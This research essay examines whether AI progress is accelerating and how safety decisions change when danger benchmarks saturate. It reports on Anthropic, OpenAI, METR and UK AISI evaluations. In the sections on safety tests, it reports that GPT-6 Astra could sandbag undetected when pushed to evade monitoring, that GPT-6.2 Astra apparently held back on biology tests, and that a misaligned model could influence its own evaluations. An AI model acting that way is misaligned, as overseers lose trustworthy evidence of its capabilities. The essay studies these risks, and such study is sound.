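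Naam finds a larger discrepancy at 80% success, with horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates based on ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates extrapolate beyond METR's measured results, so the comparison tests the extrapolation as well as the time horizon. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

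METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

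The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The result measures the size of an improvement, so better models can keep scoring higher on the same task as long as the training can be made faster. But the cost of human work is very uncertain, and the measure so far covers only one problem, which people had already improved 33-fold.

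## Is AI progress speeding up, or do the measurements only make it look that way?

Two accelerations are in dispute. Around spring 2024, the best AI models began to improve almost twice as fast as before on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and on METR's time horizons. From October 2025, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast as before on the company's own index. The first is probably real for mathematics and programming, although a change in the tests may have exaggerated it. The public evidence for the second is weaker, because it comes from one company and depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

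### The bend of April 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses its joined scale to look for accelerations. It fits a line with a single bend to the models that set a record on release, and estimates the date of the bend as part of the fit. It counts an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend is more than twice the slope before it. In the real data, the bend came in April 2024 and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, an increase of 1.95 times, just below the threshold.

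METR's time horizon began growing about 1.75 times as fast at about the same time, as its doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total computing budget only while it is a small share of that budget.

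For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the results available at a given date and compared their predictions with the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI then repeated the test from later dates. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the results clearly favoured acceleration.

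Two separate straight lines predicted those three measures best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also checked that more frequent releases had not created the acceleration, by filling in values for the days between releases and weighting each day equally.

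Reasoning models could explain the acceleration even though they arrived in September 2024, five months after the bend. A line with one bend can represent a sudden jump only by turning upward early. If the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 in September and capability also jumped by about 0.14 units, the fitted bend would move back to April. A jump of that size is plausible because it is the difference in capability between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

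### How often steady progress raises an alarm

The joined scale's acceleration detector was tested on artificial scores for models whose capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of the tests rose at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated.

Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect.

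The researchers then simulated progress with no acceleration. The detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A detection is therefore weak evidence by itself. For someone who starts with even odds that progress has sped up, a detection raises the probability to only 72%, even if the detector never misses a real acceleration. Across the range of false-alarm rates, that probability varies from 65% to 88%. The researchers recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

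These false alarms come from random variation in the scores. In the simulations, tests became harder at a constant rate, but the simulations did not include the different kinds of tests that researchers began to write in 2024.

### Tests and models evolving together

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that disputed the ECI's units gives another explanation for the bend. Researchers design tests to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. Reasoning models appeared just as researchers were publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding those tests may have weighted the ECI towards the new models' strengths.

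A change in what the tests measure could create a bend in the index. Suppose models improve at constant rates of 0.2 units a year in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning. If the old tests measure 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, the measured gain is 0.32 units a year. On new tests with the opposite weights, it is 0.68. The index appears to accelerate by a factor of 2.1, close to the figure for the real index, although the models are improving at the same rates as before.

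Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which is the evidence for such a shift. But steeper slopes alone should not distort the ECI, because its formula estimates a slope for every benchmark. If a test is twice as steep, the same increase in score counts as half as much capability.

However, the correction may be incomplete because the fit includes a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. Without the penalty, the newer tests are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, it overstates gains on the newer tests by a third. Removing that error would reduce the 1.95-fold acceleration to about 1.5-fold. This estimate is rough because the penalty also makes the slopes less sensitive to noise, and the ratio of 2 may be too high.

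A larger distortion can occur only if the mix of skills changes, as in the example, or if scores on newer tests don't follow the common curve that the ECI assumes.

### No bend on WeirdML

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, an index built from WeirdML's set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best.

That fits the argument about steeper slopes, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and did not change when the reasoning tests arrived. The mathematics index may fit too. Its only test from before 2024, the hardest level of MATH, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the other tests, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. The forum essay's author concedes that this last comparison may be wishful thinking.

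Epoch AI had already offered a different explanation, that progress may have sped up only on the kinds of task that training focuses on. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on work under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect.

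Both explanations predict a straight line on WeirdML, so the result doesn't show which is right, but it is evidence against a uniform acceleration across all tasks. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, and that other work may not have sped up as much.

### Where METR's short and long tasks meet

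The time horizon may not independently confirm the bend, even though METR uses its own tasks and times people on them, because METR's original suite joins several sets of tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single software actions that take seconds, and most of the rest come from a set of longer tasks called HCAST. Models' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

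Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because they combine many steps. A model that succeeds at 90% of single steps completes ten in a row about 35% of the time. At 95%, it completes them about 60% of the time, so a five-point improvement on single steps becomes a 25-point improvement on the ten-step task. Even if models improved steadily, their scores would climb faster once they reached the longer tasks, and so would their estimated time horizons.

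Two results support this account. METR's original trend was steeper on HCAST alone. And when METR counted all short tasks as solved, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by about a quarter, as one would expect if one curve has to fit two task sets with different slopes.

The ECI and the time horizon may share a flaw, because on both scales harder and steeper tests took over at about the time reasoning models arrived. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears. Either way, the length of the tasks models can complete did begin to grow faster, but the change in tests casts doubt on whether this reflects faster growth in some underlying ability.

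The acceleration in the mathematics index is harder to attribute to measurement alone. Epoch AI built the index from answers to individual questions and estimated a separate slope for each question, so it depends less on how researchers group questions into benchmarks. Together with the jump when reasoning models arrived, this makes a real acceleration in mathematics and coding more likely than a pure measurement artefact. It is uncertain whether the pace rose by half or doubled.

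### Anthropic since October 2025

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to internal data at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year.

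Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period starts around the time of the 2024 bend, so this would be a second speedup.

The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which progress may have jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the same pace. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it.

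A single jump would leave later models on a line parallel to the old one, while a faster pace would carry them further and further above it. METR could check this with unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and when they finished training: Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Their scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and thezvi argues that these scores rule out the single jump.

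A chart that includes both released and unreleased models should date them all by the same event. If it dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months earlier, 15 months of progress would appear to have taken 12, making the pace look 25% faster. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 might not account for this error, because confidence intervals reflect the scatter of the scores around the trend.

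### One company or the whole frontier?

The ECI's public record, given earlier, shows no second acceleration up to June 2026. The record rose by 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or about 17 points a year, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, but a doubling would have required 34.

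One reason for the difference is that a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks this explains much of Anthropic's public acceleration. METR also lists an unusually slow start, from 2023 to 2025, as one reason it may have overestimated the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's models did improve faster, but the world's best models did not.

The other reason is that the September ECI data leave out all unreleased models, including the three that METR examined, which finished training in July or later. If progress sped up inside the companies in the summer, the speedup would not appear in the public index until they released the models. Other developers may have unreleased models too, so their internal progress is just as hard to judge.

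### Evidence besides the benchmarks

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It estimates, with large uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

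This disagreement is more about what caused the acceleration than whether it happened. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds a third possible cause, that AI progress became easier to make. For example, reinforcement learning brought large gains relative to the effort put into it. These gains are real, but they come mainly on tasks that a computer can check, and the AECI concentrates on those tasks.

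METR's interviews with about 15 key staff were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them, and because each person finishing some of their work 12 times as fast doesn't make the company advance 12 times as fast.

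The amount of code engineers produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of little change. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into research output. On standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output in every version of the calculation. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because output rises more slowly than the amount of code. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the gain is smaller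 if agents write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Revenue growth can also appear to accelerate even if no individual company is growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd explains that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

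The effect can be large. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. This is the same problem as the changing mix of tests, so industry-wide revenue can't settle the question. Each company's own revenue would be better evidence.

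### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

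Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

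Because of the redactions, outsiders have only the index, with the weaknesses already described, and METR's statement that the hidden evidence supports the same conclusion. That statement has some value because METR reached its conclusions independently and named reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. For instance, it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects on real work.

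According to thezvi, METR's staff had also not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Naam's objection from real work

Naam argues that indexes and extrapolated time horizons exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. At 80% success, horizons inferred from capability indexes are 33 and 41 times as long as those in the OpenAI and Google data described earlier.

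If benchmark tasks were always 33 times easier than real ones of the same length, the time horizons for both would double at the same pace. The horizon for real work would lag by about five doublings, or a little under two years at METR's rate since 2023.

Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that holds elsewhere, the benchmarks show an acceleration that does not appear in real work.

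On the rough curves drawn earlier through the same company's success rates for March and October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, compared with about every 4.3 months for METR's benchmark horizon. But the 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Both results can hold because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve, moving the 50% point much further out but barely moving the 80% point. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie well below the two-hour tasks used in this calculation. Still, they suggest that agents can now complete more long tasks but are not much more reliable on short ones. People who need dependable work would notice less progress than people who can check the results and discard failures.

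Another answer to Naam is that people choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, researchers may hand over vaguer or more difficult work, so a three-hour task in October could be harder than one in March. Success rates would then understate progress. OpenAI could measure this effect by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks from March.

Naam's data are evidence against using the AECI to predict how long an agent can work alone on an ordinary research project. They are consistent with METR's main finding, because METR limits that finding to well-specified tasks and says it is less certain about broader ones.

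### Observations that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to check the 2024 bend would be to fit the scale twice, once with only the benchmarks from before the bend and once with only those from after it. A real acceleration should appear in both fits. If the change of tests caused the bend, each fit would give a straight line, and the bend would appear only when researchers joined them. Tests with enough range are hard to find because the best models score near the top of the old ones and early models score close to zero on the new ones. WeirdML spans a wide range of capability, so running it on more models from before September 2024 would show whether its straight line is a real exception.

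METR's newer task suite allows a similar test for time horizons. If the trend bent in 2024 because models had reached the point where one set of tasks ends and a set of longer ones begins, it should also bend when models reach other such points. If the bend stayed at the same date after METR changed the mix of tasks, it would be much better evidence that progress sped up.

Another approach is to measure how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, which avoids the question of whether the scale's units are equal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this compute falls about sixfold a year. If that progress doubled in speed, the compute would fall 36-fold a year. The present estimate is too imprecise to detect such a change, because results range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction depending on the model family. Anthropic gave METR internal data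 on algorithmic efficiency, but the public report relies mainly on the AECI.

Future releases will test the second acceleration on the public index. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026, the ECI would reach about 176 in June 2027 at its recent trend of 14 points a year, and about 190 at double that pace. That gap is several times the uncertainty in a single model's score. But to show that the whole frontier has accelerated, models from several companies would have to sustain the faster pace on tests that none of them had used to guide training.

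Evidence from outside the benchmarks would be most useful if it measured the same thing every year. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of faster growth. These counts can also mislead, because people may look harder for discoveries once AI makes the search easier. But unlike benchmark tasks, the discoveries aren't chosen to match the abilities of the latest models.

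## What happens to safety decisions when the tests run out?

AI developers use some benchmarks to decide how much protection a new model needs. A low score on a hard hacking test, for example, is evidence that the model can't yet do serious damage that way. Once models saturate the test, the developer loses that evidence. It then has to find other grounds for calling the model safe, or assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with its tests of whether a model can do AI research.

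### Ruling a capability in or out

One good demonstration can show that a model has a capability. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. Finding them shows that the model can find such flaws, whatever it scores on other tests.

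To rule out a dangerous capability, developers often test a model on tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, so that any model capable of the dangerous task should pass them. A model that fails probably can't do the dangerous task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to.

Suppose such a test has 20 tasks, which we treat as independent. If a model fails all 20, its true success rate is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 1, this puts its capability at least 1.8 units below the test's difficulty. If the model solves all 20, its capability is at least 1.8 units above the difficulty, and could just as well be 20 units above.

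A low score also has to reflect the best the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of AI code run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up counts as 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model, gives a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness, more than double the result with the standard one. The standard result was therefore less than 214-fold, which would have put the model below the 300-fold threshold.

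Models may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### How safety policies use these limits

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also cover OpenAI's own use of the model during development.

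Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly. The research threshold for Opus 4.6, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic also set lower thresholds on easier tests. If a model stayed below them, Anthropic could clear it with little further argument.

When tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI has sometimes treated the doubt as a reason to act. It applied its safeguards for High biological capability to GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*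 (2026). By the September launch, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating.

Under such a rule, a developer doesn't need to establish an upper limit on a model's capability to justify protection. But the rule stops working at the top of the scale. thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so further gains in cybersecurity capability can't trigger anything new.

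### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but its automated tests could not support that judgment. The tests included speeding up code, training small models and carrying out self-contained research tasks. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, and Anthropic said it would probably stop using them.

The judgment rested mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff said whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either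 been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

METR, which had access to the survey questions and other unpublished material, found this evidence weak. Its main objection to the survey, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero would have chosen the same answer, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low.

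METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the safety decision, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, but it had seen only summaries. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so the result is 15 out of 16 with one answer unclear.

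The written comments were more useful than the count because they described specific weaknesses that a later model can be checked for. Staff reported that the model struggled to revise plans when it received new information, lost track of context in large codebases and lacked taste in finding simple solutions.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

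In February, Anthropic thought models could well cross the threshold in the near future. But in July it still judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. If that is right, the tests that Opus 4.6 saturated were much easier than the work they were meant to represent.

However, full automation may be the wrong threshold. METR argues that AI could greatly speed up progress by running all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled since October 2025, which supports this objection because much of that period came before the July judgment.

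Anthropic has since changed its policy. Version 3.0 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on regular reports about the overall risk from the company's models, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Decisions therefore depend less on any one test, but outsiders have fewer fixed criteria to check them against.

### Which safety tests have saturated?

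The table lists tests that Anthropic and OpenAI described as saturated, or nearly so, in two system cards from 2026.

| Model | Saturated tests | What the developer turned to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Most automated AI research tests | Staff survey |
| | All cybersecurity tests | Plans for harder tests and more monitoring for misuse |
| | Older tests of safeguards (nearly saturated) | Harder versions |
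| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard tests with harmful requests | Production Benchmarks, based on difficult conversations with real users |
| | Two prompt-injection tests | Attacks by an automated system, GPT-Red |

Developers don't always mean the same thing by "saturated". Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but an exercise counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with only a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 96% by this measure. This scoring is reasonable for a test of dangerous capabilities, since attackers can also try many times. On CyberGym, which Anthropic also counts as saturated, the model succeeded on 66% of single attempts, so the test still had room to measure improvement.

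A high score on a test of safeguards is reassuring, unlike a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities. One such safeguard is resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18. But at a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent attempts. A test with a few hundred cases can barely measure failures this rare, even though they matter when models are used so widely.

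OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement have lasted longer. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the High level in this area. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement. The tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing fast code for an OpenAI chip and shortening the training of a small language model. On the last of these, thezvi calls the improvement a huge jump. In thezvi's view, the tests do not give a full picture but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

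### Biology: high scores and unclear thresholds

Knowledge tests no longer offer much reassurance about biological weapons. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

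Opus 4.6 was also the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out thresholds on all six short computational biology tasks. It scored 60% on questions about creative biology, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic could not say what score would indicate danger, so it did not treat the results as strong evidence either way.

Anthropic therefore gave more weight to uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. In one trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach.

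| Model helping the experts | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both thresholds, so the change did not affect the decision about it. But results improved with each increase in the time allowed, so the trials can't show whether newer models helped more. A group with a week might have made fewer mistakes with the same model.

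Evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability. OpenAI's own tests for High capability in biology showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses, according to thezvi. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. If so, the low scores can't be used to rule out High capability, but weaker biology skills or differences between the tests could also explain them.

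### Cybersecurity: five months to build, twelve runs out of twelve

AISI's cybersecurity tests saturated quickly. On apprentice-level tasks, models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, a simulated network with a planted route for attackers, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

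Its harder successor, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released only two months later and one generation on, broke in on all 11 attempts that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so on all 12 of its attempts.

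Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The results may overstate the danger to a well-defended company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A router fault also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could make the models more effective. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but advised organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025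 or earlier.

### What a perfect score on a danger test tells us

Saturation of a test for dangerous capabilities is itself a warning, and the warning is stronger when fewer harmless models would also saturate the test. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and any dangerous model would saturate the test. A near-perfect score raises that estimate to 36% if 20% of harmless models would also saturate the test, but only to 11% if 90% would.

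Zero Energy is closer to the first case, because breaking into a hardened network is much of what the test is meant to detect. Anthropic's saturated research tests may be closer to the second, if the company was right that Opus 5 could not replace its staff. Either way, saturation removes a reason for confidence, so a developer that keeps the same safeguards needs another reason to trust them.

Acting on the warning means adding safeguards, which also block legitimate work. Developers can block less of it by varying the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The main question is then whether the safeguards hold, which developers also have to test.

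### Surveys, trials and outside reviewers

None of the main substitutes for a saturated test is fast, cheap and independent at once.

| Substitute | Time | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Probably days | Low | Low, because the staff work for the developer |
| Uplift trial | Three days of work in Anthropic's creative biology trial, plus grading | 20 PhDs for up to 20 hours each, plus expert graders | Depends on who designs and grades it |
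| Outside review with inside access | 52 days for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 case | Mainly specialists' time | Higher, but Anthropic could veto publication |
| Government test | Five months to build Zero Energy, then hours per run | $168 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, plus construction | High |

Surveys can be improved with little effort. METR recommends neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Surveys can also ask what people would give up, as OpenAI did when it asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This question may be easier to answer than one about future automation, but it measures how useful the agents are and doesn't establish an upper limit on what they can do.

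Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they measure the actual risk more directly than benchmarks do. But they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its trial with software developers unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit of AI. In a safety test, the same error could make a model look safer than it is.

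Outside reviewers can find faults that a company misses or has little reason to publicise, as METR did with the survey. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. But METR began its review a month after Opus 4.6 came out, too late to affect the original release decision. To influence a release, reviewers would need access before launch and enough time to use it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe Opus 4.6 for biological risks.

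Time pressure affects the developer's own tests too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to assess it, but considers the risk small in this case because it found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. Reviewers who receive only the finished results would be unlikely to notice such influence.

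## Which kinds of test stay informative for longer?

No design has kept a benchmark informative indefinitely. The most durable tests either cover a wide range of difficulty or demand something that models still do unreliably, such as reading pictures correctly or finishing professional work without a serious mistake. Hiding or refreshing the questions makes scores more trustworthy but adds little room for them to rise. Most remedies keep a test useful for months rather than years longer, so measuring a long trend also requires reusing questions and retesting models from one version of a test to the next.

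### Larger tests and expert authors

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the sampling error, so a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. But at GPQA Diamond's cost of roughly $500 a question, the 3,650 questions needed to detect a one-point gap between models scoring near 95% would cost about $1.8 million. Adding questions of the same difficulty also adds no headroom, because models that can solve all of them will tie regardless of the test's length.

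Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI as an example of one that had lasted. That example is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scores 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90% on the test's second version, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Experts also wrote FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). FrontierMath's hardest tier is saturated, but HLE still had headroom after 21 months.

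Breadth may explain part of the difference between HLE and FrontierMath. HLE covers dozens of fields, and models improve at different rates across them, whereas FrontierMath covers only mathematics. A wide range of difficulty also keeps a test informative for longer. The slopes that Epoch AI estimates for its capability index (ECI) imply that, at the recent pace of progress, going from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. But fewer of a wide-ranging test's questions are near the level of the best models at any given time, so it separates them less sharply.

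### Private questions

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so a high score on a private test remains evidence of ability. Artificial Analysis has given private tests more weight in its index for this reason.

Keeping questions private doesn't make them harder, though. GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest FrontierMath problems and, with OpenAI's adapter, ARC-AGI-3, although neither score came from public questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only four of the 60 tests they studied were private.

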